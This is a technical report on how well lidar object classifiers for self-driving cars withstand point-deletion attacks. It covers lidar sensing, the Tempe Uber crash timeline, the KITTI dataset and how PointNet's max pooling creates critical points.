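# Adversarial Robustness of Lidar Object Classifiers for Self-Driving Cars on the KITTI Dataset

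## Why a self-driving car's lidar recognition has to withstand attack

A lidar object classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes the points a laser scanner has measured on an object and labels the object, for example as a "car", "pedestrian" or "cyclist". Its adversarial robustness is how reliably it still labels objects correctly when someone alters those points to fool it. Much of the interest in this robustness comes from self-driving cars, many of which use lidar to detect what is around them. In *Robustness of 3D Deep Learning in an Adversarial Setting*, Wicker and Kwiatkowska (2019) showed that such networks can fail after an attacker deletes a small number of well-chosen points. Part of their evidence came from KITTI, a public collection of street scans recorded from a car in Germany.

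### From laser pulse to point cloud

Lidar (light detection and ranging) measures distance by timing light. The sensor fires a brief infrared laser pulse in a known direction. When the pulse hits a surface, some of the light scatters back to a detector next to the laser, which registers its arrival. If the round trip takes time *t*, the surface is at distance *d* = *ct*/2, where *c* is the speed of light, because the light covers the distance twice. For a wall 30 metres away, *t* is about 200 nanoseconds.

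Each such measurement, called a lidar return, combines the direction of the pulse with the measured distance to fix a point in space, with coordinates *x*, *y* and *z*. The sensor repeats this many thousands of times as it sweeps its surroundings, and the points from one full sweep, or scan, make up a point cloud. The cloud is only a list of coordinates, often with a brightness value for each return, so software has to infer the surfaces, the outlines and where one object stops and the next begins.

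A laser pulse does not pass through a car door, so each scan records only the side of an object that faces the sensor. If the sensor is behind a parked car and slightly to its left, the point cloud will include points from the boot and left side but none from the bonnet. A lamp post or another car in between removes more points, which is called natural occlusion. Wicker and Kwiatkowska study missing points partly because a recognition model will rarely receive full information about an object and has to work from "a single-angle, partially-occluded view".

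The data becomes even sparser with distance. The sensor sends out pulses at roughly fixed angular steps, so the gaps between neighbouring points widen in proportion to the distance, and the number of points on an object falls with the square of the distance. A pedestrian 40 metres away returns about a sixteenth as many points as one at 10 metres. A classifier therefore often has few points to work with even without an attack, especially when an object is far away and the car still has the most room to brake.

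### From point cloud to brakes

*SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a survey of 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception, divides a self-driving car's software into perception, planning and control. Perception starts with a detector, which searches the whole scan, draws a 3D box around each object it finds and attaches a confidence score and usually a class. A tracker then matches boxes from one scan to the next to follow each object and estimate its speed and heading. Prediction extends that movement a few seconds into the future. The planner checks whether any predicted path crosses the car's own path and changes the plan if one does. The control stage turns the plan into steering, acceleration and braking.

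Each stage treats the previous stage's output as correct. Khan and colleagues consider this the central weakness of the design, because an error in perception can cause a faulty predicted path, which can lead to needless hard braking or a collision.

Wicker and Kwiatkowska attacked object classifiers, which do a narrower job than detectors. A classifier labels an object that a person or another program has already found and cut out of the scene. In the KITTI experiments, a human had drawn a box around the object, and the points inside it were the network's entire input. The classifier is a function *N* that maps a set of points *x* to a class *y* = *N*(*x*). It can mislabel a pedestrian but cannot overlook her, because she has already been located, whereas a detector can make both mistakes. A successful attack on a classifier therefore shows that classification, on which later stages may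 depend, is fragile, but it does not by itself show that a car would drive into anything.

### What a wrong class did in Tempe

A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of March 18, 2018, showed how much later stages can depend on the class. A Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with an experimental driving system struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) obtained the system's recorded data, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives a timeline of how the software classified her in the last six seconds before impact.

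The car carried one roof-mounted lidar with a range of over 100 metres, eight radars and eleven cameras. Its software classified objects as vehicles, pedestrians, bicyclists or "other", and used the class to help predict their movement. It normally gave a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of travelling along that lane. It gave an "other" object no goal and assumed that the object would stay where it was. It also gave no explicit goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, but it could still predict a crossing from the pedestrian's observed speed, as long as it kept classifying her as a pedestrian.

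Besides the goal, the prediction used the object's earlier positions. Whenever the object's class changed, the software stopped using those positions and treated the object as new.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path | Effect on her track |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None; not on the car's path | First detection; radar estimates a speed |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Static | New object: no history, no velocity |
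| 4.2 | Vehicle (lidar) | Static | Class change; no history |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | Class holds; history available |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and along the left lane | History lost at every change |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static | Class change; no history |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | Class holds; history available |
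| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane | Class change; no history |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully on its path | Class change; no history, but a goal |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian. She was walking from the car's left to its right, and a handful of successive positions would have shown this, but the software discarded her earlier positions each time it changed her class. At 3.9 and again at 2.5 seconds it did have some history, but it still predicted that she would travel along the left lane, because it had misclassified her and assumed she would go where vehicles and bicycles in that lane normally go.

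The car still had time to stop 3.9 seconds before impact, when it was about 243 feet (74 metres) from the point of impact and travelling at just under 45 mph. By simple arithmetic, steady braking at about 3 metres per second squared would have stopped it in that distance, and the system allowed braking of up to 7. By the time her predicted path crossed the car's, 1.2 seconds before impact, stopping would have required braking harder than that limit. Uber had also programmed a one-second pause before any emergency braking because it was concerned about false alarms. When the pause ended, braking within the limit still could not prevent the collision. In that case the system was designed to sound an alert and slow the car gradually, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

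This failure happened without an attack or any tampering with the lidar, and the system reported no sensor faults on that trip. The NTSB attributed the probable cause to the safety operator in the driver's seat, who had been looking down at her phone, rather than to misclassification. It listed Uber's poor safety culture among the contributing factors. It also found that Uber had failed to manage the risk from known limitations of the software, including its inability to classify the pedestrian and predict her path. Uber has since changed the software so that an object keeps its history when its class changes, which should make the same chain of errors less likely. Other developers' systems may never have discarded that history.

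Still, Tempe is a useful case for studying attacks. The repeated changes of label did more harm than any single wrong label, so an attacker who could make a classifier alternate between two wrong labels would have done well against that design.

### Chance errors and chosen ones

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually only slightly, to make a model give a wrong answer. The relevant kind here is the occlusion attack, in which the attacker deletes chosen points from an object until the classifier labels the object differently.

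Whether such an attack should worry anybody depends on the threat model, which describes what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Wicker and Kwiatkowska use the standard division of attackers by knowledge. A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture and its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and can use them to find the best attack. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and observe the outputs, or in extreme cases has only a collection of past input-output pairs. The distinction is not strict, because a black-box attacker can train a substitute model and attack it with white-box methods, and researchers have found that the resulting attacks often work on the real target too.

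Carrying out an attack is the harder part for lidar. An attacker with the point cloud on a computer can delete any point, but an attacker at the roadside has to act on the sensor or the light that reaches it, so physics and equipment determine which points they can remove.

Random loss of points is also different from worst-case loss. Sensors drop returns all the time, so it is natural to test a classifier by deleting points at random and measuring how often it is still right. According to Wicker and Kwiatkowska, all the earlier work they knew of on the robustness of 3D networks had tested them this way, and the networks had appeared robust. Their opening example is a person in a winter coat and beanie, taken from a standard set of digital 3D shapes. A well-known network classified the figure correctly from 2,048 points, but classified it as a plant after 32 of them were removed.

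The two findings are compatible, as a count shows. There are roughly 10⁷⁰ ways to choose 32 points out of 2,048. Suppose only one choice in a billion fools the network. A tester who tries ten thousand random deletions will almost certainly see no failures and report that the model is robust. Yet some 10⁶¹ choices would fool it, and an attacker with a good search method needs to find only one. Random testing estimates how often a model fails when the points are chosen by chance, but provides almost no evidence of how it performs when an attacker chooses them.

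The worst case is informative even for people who do not expect attackers. If a network keeps its answer under the worst possible deletion of 32 points, it keeps it under every deletion of 32 points, including those that rain, dirt or a passing cyclist might cause. A network that fails in the worst case lacks that guarantee, but the failure does not show how often it would go wrong on an ordinary drive.

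### Who relies on lidar in late 2026

Alphabet's Waymo, the largest robotaxi operator in the United States, uses lidar in the spinning domes on its cars' roofs (Theresa, 2026, *What Are Those Spinning Domes On Top Of Waymo Cars For?*). Its newest system has four lidar units, 13 cameras and six radars (Waymo, 2024). The first vehicle with that system is a van called the Ojai, which Waymo opened to all riders in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles in August (Washenko, 2026, *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities*). In May, Waymo (2026) reported a total of over 20 million fully autonomous trips in more than 11 cities. Outside commentator Mario Herger estimates that the fleet has 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles in 15 American metropolitan areas (Herger, 2026, *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*).

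Consumer cars matter more in numbers. The Chinese manufacturer Hesai shipped 628,275 lidars in the second quarter of 2026, according to Hesai (2026), and about 729,700 in the third. About 638,100 of the third-quarter lidars were for driver-assistance systems in ordinary cars, roughly two thirds more than a year earlier, according to company results reported by 刘 (2026) in *第三季度营收同比增长34.3%，激光雷达出货量同比增长超六成*. In the same article, Hesai's chief executive says that a Level 3 automation project with Mercedes-Benz is on schedule. At Level 3, the car drives itself under set conditions, and the driver may look away until the car signals the driver to take over.

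The third-quarter filing, Hesai's *内幕消息截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), lists Cadillac, Geely and Great Wall Motor among the carmakers that have newly chosen its high-end sensor. It also cites the research firm Yole Group as saying that Hesai held 62% of the 2025 market for robotaxi lidar. These are a supplier's figures about its own success, and sensors chosen for future models are not yet on the road. Still, lidar is clearly becoming more common in cars, and Waymo, which designs its own, describes the same trend. In a February post on its new sensors, Waymo (2026) wrote that its latest lidar had benefited from falling costs across the industry, "especially as affordable lidar increasingly appears in consumer vehicles".

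In most of those consumer cars, a human is still supposed to watch the road. A Waymo has nobody in the driver's seat, so it lacks the human fallback that Uber counted on in Tempe. But Waymo says its cameras, radar and lidar work together as one system, and the cameras may still clearly show an object that the lidar software misidentifies.

### What the rules ask of carmakers

Some regulation already touches on interference with sensors. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) makes cybersecurity a condition of type approval, the official clearance a vehicle model needs before sale in countries that apply the rule. The maker must assess the model's risks exhaustively, considering every threat listed in the regulation's fifth annex. It must protect the model against the risks it identifies, test that protection before approval, and build in measures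 to detect and prevent attacks. The authority must refuse approval if the maker skips a listed threat or tests too little.

Two entries on the list are relevant to lidar. One is "interference with short range wireless systems or sensors". The other is manipulation of the information a sensor collects, and its example is a magnet held near a gearbox sensor.

That is weaker support than it first appears, because the regulation never mentions lidar. The first entry is under a heading about connectivity and wireless communications, so a maker could argue that it covers only wireless sensors, though the wider reading seems more natural. The remedies listed for the two entries are security controls on systems with remote access and measures against unauthorised access. Neither would protect against a laser pointed at the car from the pavement. Two other passages are more helpful. Where a listed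 remedy is irrelevant or insufficient, UNECE requires the maker to find another that works. For falsified vehicle data, the annex suggests comparing information from different sources, which is roughly what a car does when it checks its lidar against its cameras.

So a manufacturer that follows the regulation has to consider manipulated sensors and show the authority some evidence that it did. The regulation does not specify how many missing points a recognition system must tolerate, or who chooses which points are missing. It also does not apply to Waymo's American fleet, because the United States is not a party to the 1958 agreement under which it operates.

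A regulator who wanted to fill that gap would first need to know whether someone can make a self-driving car misread or miss an object by making some of the object's lidar points disappear.

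## What the KITTI dataset provides and how objects are cut out of it

Wicker and Kwiatkowska ran most of their tests on digital 3D shapes. Only the KITTI objects came from lidar scans of real streets, so the results on them matter most for self-driving cars. But KITTI has no ready-made set of separate objects, so Wicker and Kwiatkowska had to build their own classification task from its labelled boxes, and some of their choices affect how to interpret their results.

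### Five days around Karlsruhe

KITTI is named after the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, whose researchers made the dataset. Geiger, Lenz and colleagues report in *Vision meets Robotics* that they drove a Volkswagen Passat estate in and around Karlsruhe in daytime on 26, 28, 29 and 30 September and 3 October 2011. They recorded six hours of traffic on motorways, country roads and inner-city streets, and put about a quarter of it online as raw data, mainly the parts with labelled objects.

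The car carried four cameras, a GPS and motion unit, and a Velodyne HDL-64E lidar mounted 1.73 metres above the road. This lidar has 64 lasers at different vertical angles in a housing that spins ten times a second. Each turn produces one scan, which averages about 120,000 points. For each point, KITTI stores three coordinates and a reflectance value, which is the brightness of the return.

The lidar scanner takes a tenth of a second to complete a turn. A car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres in that time, so its motion slightly distorts each scan. To limit the mismatch between the scans and the camera images, the KITTI team fitted a switch that triggered the cameras whenever the scanner faced forward.

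Geiger and colleagues give the lidar's range as 120 metres. Velodyne's *HDL-64E S2 and S2.1 High Definition LiDAR Sensor User's Manual* gives that range for surfaces that reflect about 80% of the light, and a range of 50 metres for those that reflect about 10%, such as road surface.

### How many points land on a car

The sensor collects about 1.3 million points a second, or 130,000 per turn. Each of its 64 lasers records about 2,030 points per turn, one every 0.18° around the circle. The beams span 26.8° vertically, so they are 0.43° apart on average.

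These two angles are enough to estimate the number of points on an object. A flat surface of width *w* and height *h* that faces the sensor at distance *d* spans roughly *w*/*d* by *h*/*d* radians. Dividing each span by the matching angular step gives the number of columns and rows of points, and their product is the total. At 20 metres, the rear of a car 1.8 metres wide and 1.5 metres high spans 5.2° by 4.3°, which gives about 29 columns and 10 rows, or 290 points.

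| Distance to the car's rear | Points, with beams 0.43° apart | Points, with beams 0.33° apart |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 290 | 370 |
| 40 m | 70 | 90 |
| 60 m | 30 | 40 |

The last column accounts for the uneven spacing of the beams. In the S2 version of the sensor, whose vertical field of view matches KITTI's, Velodyne set the upper 32 beams a third of a degree apart and the lower 32 half a degree apart. The upper group covers angles from 2° above the horizontal to about 8° below it. On a flat road, a car 20 or more metres from a sensor mounted at 1.73 metres lies entirely within that band, so it gets about 30% more points than the average spacing implies. Real counts are often lower than either estimate because dark paint returns little light, rear windows let much of it through, and other traffic may block part of the view.

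By the first method, a pedestrian half a metre wide and 1.7 metres tall gets about 90 points at 20 metres and 22 at 40 metres. At 74 metres, the distance from which Uber's car could still have stopped in Tempe, KITTI's sensor would get six or seven points from a pedestrian.

In the KITTI paper, Geiger and colleagues give the angular resolution as 0.09°, half the step used here. A researcher who relied on that figure would expect twice as many points on every car. They almost certainly copied it from Velodyne's specifications, which list 0.09° as the main figure. The step depends on how fast the sensor spins, because the lasers fire at a constant rate. The table in Velodyne's manual gives 0.0864° at five turns a second and 0.1728° at ten, the speed KITTI used. The paper's other numbers also rule out 0.09°, because at that step 64 lasers would produce 256,000 points per turn and about 2.6 million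 a second, twice what the paper reports. The data sheet for a later version, Velodyne's *HDL-64E S3*, gives a range of 0.08° to 0.35° for spin rates from 5 to 20 turns a second.

### What the annotators labelled

Human annotators drew a 3D box around each object of a kind that can move, such as a car or pedestrian. Geiger, Lenz and Urtasun report in *Are we ready for Autonomous Driving?* that 22 annotators made the 3D labels, while workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, judged how much of each object was hidden. Each box has a class, a length, width and height, a position, and a yaw angle, which is the direction the object faces on the ground. The annotators did not record tilt, so a box stays level even if the car is on a ramp.

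KITTI's annotators labelled only objects that the reference camera could see. The camera covers about 90° and the lidar covers the full circle, so roughly three quarters of every scan has no labels. A car behind the Passat that carried the sensors appears in the point cloud, but it has no bounding box to cut it out with.

KITTI has eight classes. Dataset Ninja, a catalogue of image datasets, gives these counts for the public training part of the object benchmark:

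| Class | Objects | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 28,742 | 70.8% |
| Pedestrian | 4,487 | 11.1% |
| Van | 2,914 | 7.2% |
| Cyclist | 1,627 | 4.0% |
| Truck | 1,094 | 2.7% |
| Misc (trailers, Segways) | 973 | 2.4% |
| Tram | 511 | 1.3% |
| Person sitting | 222 | 0.5% |

An independent count in *The Impact of Different Backbone Architecture on Autonomous Vehicle Dataset* (2023) agrees to within two objects in every class. The training set also has 11,295 "don't care" areas, where reporting an object does not count against a detector.

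Cars outnumber trucks 26 to one. A network trained on these objects in their natural proportions gets few examples of trucks, and it can score well by classifying only cars correctly.

### How KITTI scores a detector

The object benchmark has 7,481 training scans and 7,518 test scans, each with a matching camera image, and 80,256 labelled objects in all. The training labels are public, but the test labels stay on a server that scores submissions, according to TIB's *KITTI 3D dataset*, an entry in a German research library's data catalogue. Researchers therefore have to cut objects out of the training scans or the raw recordings.

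KITTI's *Object Detection Evaluation 2012* (2012) defines three difficulty levels and ranks detectors by the middle one. Truncation is the share of an object that lies outside the image.

| Level | Minimum height in the image | Visibility | Maximum truncation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 40 pixels | Fully visible | 15% |
| Moderate | 25 pixels | Partly occluded | 30% |
| Hard | 25 pixels | Difficult to see | 50% |

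The height limits are in camera pixels, but they also roughly limit distance. The original images are 1,392 pixels wide and cover about 90°, so a car 1.5 metres high is 40 pixels tall at about 26 metres and 25 pixels tall at about 42 metres. By the estimate above, its rear would have about 170 lidar points at 26 metres and 65 at 42 metres. Most of the benchmark therefore concerns objects much closer than the sensor's maximum range. Even so, human annotators failed to recognise about 2% of the boxes at the Hard level.

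To decide whether a detector has found an object, KITTI compares the detector's box with the human one. The measure is intersection over union (IoU), the volume the two boxes share divided by the volume they cover together:

IoU = volume(*A* ∩ *B*) / volume(*A* ∪ *B*)

Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that do not overlap have an IoU of 0. KITTI requires an IoU of at least 0.7 for cars and 0.5 for pedestrians and cyclists. The car threshold is strict. If a detector gets the size and direction of a four-metre car right but places the box δ metres too far forward, the IoU is (4 − δ)/(4 + δ), which falls below 0.7 once δ exceeds 71 centimetres. For a car 1.8 metres wide, the sideways limit is 32 centimetres. A driving system could probably cope with a box 40 centimetres to the side, but KITTI counts it as a false alarm and the car as missed.

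Whoever uses a detector also has to choose how high a confidence score to require before accepting a box. A low threshold finds more of the real objects, which raises recall, the share of real objects found. It usually also lets in more false alarms, which lowers precision, the share of reported objects that are real. Average precision (AP) summarises this trade-off in one number. For a set of recall levels *R*, it is

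AP = (1/|*R*|) × Σ *p*(*r*), summed over all *r* in *R*,

where *p*(*r*) is the best precision the detector achieves at recall *r* or higher. KITTI calculates AP separately for each class.

Until 8 October 2019, KITTI used 11 recall levels, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. It then switched to 40, following a suggestion from researchers at the street-imagery company Mapillary. The new levels run from 1/40 to 1, leaving out zero. Under the old rule, a detector that made one correct, high-confidence detection and found nothing else got full precision at recall zero, and so an AP of 1/11, or 9%. Under the new rule, it scores zero if there are more than 40 objects to find. For a good detector the change is smaller. One that finds exactly 80% of the cars with no false alarms gets 82% under the old rule and 80% under the new one. AP figures from before and after the change are not directly comparable,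 which matters when comparing how far attacks lower detectors' scores in a 2018 paper and a 2022 one.

The three tasks in KITTI's *Object Detection Evaluation* score how well predicted boxes overlap labelled ones in the camera image, in 3D space, or seen from above. None of them tests classification alone. A detector's average precision (AP) depends on how well it finds, locates and classifies objects, so classification accuracy can't be worked out from AP.

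Classification was normally a separate step in lidar software. *PointPillars* (Lang, 2019), a paper on a fast lidar detector, describes the traditional sequence of removing the background, grouping the remaining points into clusters, and classifying each cluster. Later detectors often do all of this in one network. A classifier trained on objects cut from KITTI corresponds to the last step of the older design.

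### Cutting an object out of a scan

A program that builds a classification task from KITTI starts with one scan and one labelled box. The boxes in the raw recordings use the lidar's coordinates, but those in the benchmark files use the camera's, so the program first has to convert them with the calibration data supplied for each scan.

It then tests every point in the scan to see whether it lies inside the box. Let the centre of the box's bottom face be (*a*, *b*, *c*), its length, width and height *l*, *w* and *h*, and its yaw angle θ. For a point (*x*, *y*, *z*), the program shifts and rotates the coordinates so that the box lines up with the axes:

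*u* = (*x* − *a*) cos θ + (*y* − *b*) sin θ

*v* = −(*x* − *a*) sin θ + (*y* − *b*) cos θ

*s* = *z* − *c*

It keeps the point if *u* lies between −*l*/2 and *l*/2, *v* between −*w*/2 and *w*/2, and *s* between 0 and *h*. For a nearby car, a few hundred of the roughly 120,000 points typically remain. These may include a few points from the road under the bumper, because the box reaches the ground.

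KITTI's human-labelled boxes separate objects more cleanly than a self-driving car could on its own. Software that groups points automatically may merge a pedestrian with a lamp post or split a long truck in two, and the classifier then receives these incorrect groups as input.

Next, the program discards objects with too few points. There is no standard threshold. If it is 100 points, then by the estimate above, the rear of an unobstructed car has enough points out to about 34 metres, but a pedestrian has enough only out to about 19 metres. A higher threshold makes the task easier and shifts the mix of objects further towards cars and trucks.

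The remaining objects are at different places in the scan, so the program moves each one to a common position and scales it to a common size. Wicker and Kwiatkowska define the inputs to their networks as points inside a cube with sides of length 1. A common way to fit an object into such a cube is to subtract the smallest value on each axis and divide everything by the object's longest side. On KITTI, this makes a four-metre car and a ten-metre truck equally long. Size is one of the best ways to tell cars from trucks, but a network that receives only rescaled points must use proportions and shape instead. Dividing every object by the same fixed length would preserve the differences in size.

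Finally, the program gives each object a class, either KITTI's own label or a broader category.

### The 5,000 objects Wicker and Kwiatkowska used

Wicker and Kwiatkowska collected 5,000 objects from KITTI's driving sequences in this way and sorted them into the classes car, truck and other. They kept only boxes with "sufficient density", which they explain as easily recognisable objects, but they give no minimum number of points. Their results therefore cover objects with many points, which are mostly nearby.

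The three classes also limit which mistakes the experiment could reveal. Pedestrians, cyclists and trams presumably all fall under "other", so a network that confused a pedestrian with a tram would still be counted as correct. The most serious error the networks could make was to classify a pedestrian as a car or a truck, or the reverse. It is also unclear which class, if any, includes the vans. KITTI has more than twice as many vans as trucks, so where they were placed could change the make-up of the classes considerably.

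Wicker and Kwiatkowska also do not give the number of objects in each class. If their set had the same balance as KITTI's training labels, a program that always answered "car" would be right for 71% of the objects. The two networks they trained were 71.5% and 73% accurate before any attack, so they may have done little better than such a program. With the same balance, their test sample of 200 objects would contain about five trucks.

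Wicker and Kwiatkowska also do not state how they handled objects with too few points for PointNet, one of the two networks. PointNet normally takes a fixed number of points per object, which was 2,048 for the digital shapes, but a car's rear at 20 metres has only about 290. A programmer can repeat points until there are enough, or set a lower fixed number and drop the surplus from denser objects. The other network, VoxNet, first converts the points to a grid and can take any number.

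The answer could change how to read their percentages. If 290 points fill 2,048 places, each point appears about seven times, and deleting one copy does not alter the shape. Deleting half of the entries at random would then leave at least one copy of about 99% of the points, and a network would look very robust to random loss only because almost no points were lost. They may have avoided this, because they define the size of an input as its number of unique points. But that definition is part of their general theory, and they do not confirm that they counted the KITTI objects the same way.

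The paper also does not explain how it divided the KITTI objects between training and testing. KITTI's sequences contain ten scans a second, so a car waiting at a traffic light appears dozens of times in almost the same form. A random split would therefore test the network on near copies of its training data, and its accuracy would be higher than on cars it has never seen. Keeping each sequence entirely in one set would prevent most of this overlap.

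### KITTI's limits and its use today

All of KITTI's lidar data was recorded by one sensor on one car in one region of Germany over eight days in autumn. Geiger and colleagues listed night, tunnels, fog and rain as conditions they still wanted to record. A classifier trained on this data learns the point pattern of a 64-beam Velodyne at a fixed height, and it may do worse with a newer sensor that spaces its beams differently. Nobody interfered with the lidar during the drives, so researchers who study missing points have to delete them in software, as Wicker and Kwiatkowska did and others later did for KITTI-C, a set of artificially corrupted scans.

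Newer datasets are much larger. *3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, a survey of detection methods, gives these figures for two of the best known, Waymo Open and nuScenes:

| Dataset | Labelled boxes | Labelled scans | Boxes per scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI object benchmark | 80,256 | 14,999 | 5 |
| nuScenes | 1.4 million | 40,000 | 35 |
| Waymo Open | 12 million | over 200,000 | up to 60 |

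The difference per scan arises partly because the annotators of the two newer datasets labelled objects all around the car. Both also include night driving. nuScenes has 23 classes and uses ten of them for detection, whereas Waymo Open has four, so KITTI's eight are not unusually few.

Researchers have continued to use KITTI despite knowing about these weaknesses for years. *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (2023) describes its diversity as very limited but also calls it by far the most widely used dataset in the field. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a review of methods for explaining detectors' decisions, still lists it among the most widely used benchmarks. The software company Ultralytics offers it as a ready-made training set for its YOLO26 detector, though only for drawing boxes around objects in camera images.

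KITTI leaves new detectors little room to improve on existing ones. On its leaderboard for 2D boxes around cars, a detector published in 2025 leads with an AP of 98.06% at the Moderate level, and the twentieth entry is two percentage points behind. The dataset's age is more useful in research on attacks, because researchers can test an attack from 2019 on a detector from 2025 using the same 7,481 labelled scans.

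## How PointNet and VoxNet decide what an object is

PointNet and VoxNet, the two networks that Wicker and Kwiatkowska trained on their KITTI objects, take in points very differently, but both work in two stages. The first stage, *L*, converts the points *x* into a fixed number of values that summarise the object. The second stage, *M*, converts that summary into a class, so the whole network computes *N*(*x*) = *M*(*L*(*x*)). The second stage receives only the summary, so deleting a point can't change the class unless it changes the summary. How easily that happens depends mostly on pooling, the step that merges values from many places on the object into one.

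### ModelNet, the usual test

Most measurements of these networks come from ModelNet, a collection of digital 3D shapes. Wu, Song and colleagues (2014) built it for *3D ShapeNets* by downloading computer-aided design (CAD) models from the website 3D Warehouse and through a search engine that indexed 261 other sites. Workers on Mechanical Turk judged whether each model matched its category. The researchers then checked every model by hand and removed stray items, such as a floor or a person standing next to the object. The final collection has 151,128 models in 660 categories.

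Researchers normally use one of two subsets of ModelNet. ModelNet40 has 12,311 models in 40 categories, with 2,468 of the models set aside for testing. ModelNet10 covers ten kinds of household object, including bathtubs, chairs and toilets.

A program turns a ModelNet shape into a point cloud by scattering points over its surface, usually 1,024 or 2,048 of them. A ModelNet car therefore has points on every side, unlike a car in KITTI. *A Survey on Deep Learning Architectures for Point Cloud Classification and Segmentation* (Kamal, Kumar and Prabhakaran, 2026) calls synthetic shapes simpler to deal with because they have no noise or occlusion. A network that classifies ModelNet shapes accurately despite missing points may be less accurate on a street.

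### Why the order of the points must not matter

A point cloud reaches the network as a list in arbitrary order. If the lidar starts its rotation at a different angle, the same car's points can arrive in a different order. A list of *n* points has *n*! possible orders, and the network should give the same class for all of them. An ordinary neural network has separate weights for each position in its input, so swapping two points changes the calculation.

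Qi, Su and colleagues (2016), in *PointNet*, compared several ways of combining the points on ModelNet40:

| How the network combines the points | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary network, unsorted points | 24.2% |
| Ordinary network, sorted points | 45.0% |
| Recurrent network that takes the points one by one | 78.5% |
| Weighted sum of the points' features | 83.0% |
| Average of each feature | 83.8% |
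| Maximum of each feature | 87.1% |

Sorting the points helped only a little. Qi and colleagues point out that no rule for ordering points in space keeps the order stable when the points move slightly. Sums, averages and maximums avoid this problem because they are the same whatever order the points are in. PointNet uses the maximum, which worked best.

### PointNet, step by step

PointNet starts with the three coordinates of each point. A small side network uses the whole object to predict a 3×3 matrix, and PointNet multiplies every point by that matrix to try to put objects in a common pose. PointNet then passes each point separately through a series of layers that use the same weights for every point. These layers turn the three coordinates into 64 numbers, then 128 and finally 1,024. Partway through, a second side network predicts a 64×64 matrix that aligns the 64-number features in the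 same way.

The result is a table with one row per point and 1,024 columns, one for each feature. Max pooling keeps only the largest number in each column, so an object with any number of points becomes a single row of 1,024 numbers, the summary *L*(*x*). Two fully connected layers, with 512 and 256 units, and an output layer convert this summary into one score per class, and PointNet predicts the class with the highest score. With both alignment steps, PointNet correctly classified 89.2% of the ModelNet40 test objects.

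Qi and colleagues plotted some of the features and found that each one responded to points in its own region of space. A pooled feature is therefore roughly a test of whether the object has a point in a certain place. They also proved that a network of this kind can approximate any continuous function of a point set if it has enough features, and their proof takes the same idea to an extreme. It divides space into small cells and gives each cell *k* a feature

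*h*ₖ(*p*) = exp(−*d*(*p*, cell *k*)),

where *d* is the distance from the point *p* to the cell. The feature equals 1 for a point inside the cell and less than 1 outside, so its maximum over all points is 1 only if the cell contains a point. A PointNet built like this would amount to a voxel grid, but in practice training finds features that need far fewer numbers.

### Critical points

Since max pooling keeps only the largest value of each feature, many points leave no trace in the summary. Wicker and Kwiatkowska define the critical point set as the points whose individual removal changes it:

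*C*(*x*) = {*p* ∈ *x* : *L*(*x* \ {*p*}) ≠ *L*(*x*)}

Suppose, for example, that a network has three features instead of 1,024, and an object has four points with the features p1 = (5, 1, 0), p2 = (2, 4, 1), p3 = (1, 3, 6) and p4 = (4, 2, 3). The largest first feature is 5, from p1, the largest second feature is 4, from p2, and the largest third feature is 6, from p3.

| Points present | Pooled vector | Critical points |
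|---|---|---|
| All four | (5, 4, 6) | p1, p2, p3 |
| All but p4 | (5, 4, 6) | p1, p2, p3 |
| All but p1 | (4, 4, 6) | p2, p3, p4 |
| All but p3 | (5, 4, 3) | p1, p2, p4 |
| Only p2 and p3 | (2, 4, 6) | p2, p3 |

Deleting p4 from the full object changes nothing. Deleting p1 lowers the first feature from 5 to 4, and p4 becomes critical because it now has the largest value. Deleting p4 as well lowers the feature to 2. An attacker therefore has to recalculate the critical set while deleting points. Wicker and Kwiatkowska say this replacement is why PointNet does not fail completely as soon as an attacker has removed as many points as the critical set originally contained.

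Critical points also differ in importance. Removing p3 halves the third feature, while removing p1 reduces the first feature by a fifth. Whether either removal changes the class depends on the second stage of the network, which may assign the same class with or without the point.

### What PointNet's theorem guarantees

Qi and colleagues proved a theorem about missing and added points. Let *h*(*p*) be the *K* features of a point, let *u*(*S*) be the maximum of each feature over an object *S*, and let the network's output be *f*(*S*) = γ(*u*(*S*)), where γ stands for the layers after pooling. Then every object *S* has a critical set *C*ₛ and an upper-bound set *N*ₛ such that

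*f*(*T*) = *f*(*S*) whenever *C*ₛ ⊆ *T* ⊆ *N*ₛ, and |*C*ₛ| ≤ *K*.

For the proof, let *C*ₛ contain one point that reaches the maximum for each of the *K* features. It has at most *K* members, and they alone produce the pooled vector. Let *N*ₛ contain every possible point whose features are all at or below the pooled values. Adding such points cannot raise any maximum. In the example, *C*ₛ is {p1, p2, p3}. Adding a point with features (4, 4, 5) would not change the pooled vector, but adding one with (0, 5, 0) would.

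This critical set can differ from the one in Wicker and Kwiatkowska's definition when points tie. If the object contained two copies of p1, deleting either copy would change nothing, so neither would be critical by their definition, but deleting both would lower the first feature. In such cases, the proof always uses one of the copies. Ties arise when a program pads sparse objects with repeated points, as Qi and colleagues did when they tested PointNet on handwritten digits. They noted that it makes no difference which point the program repeats.

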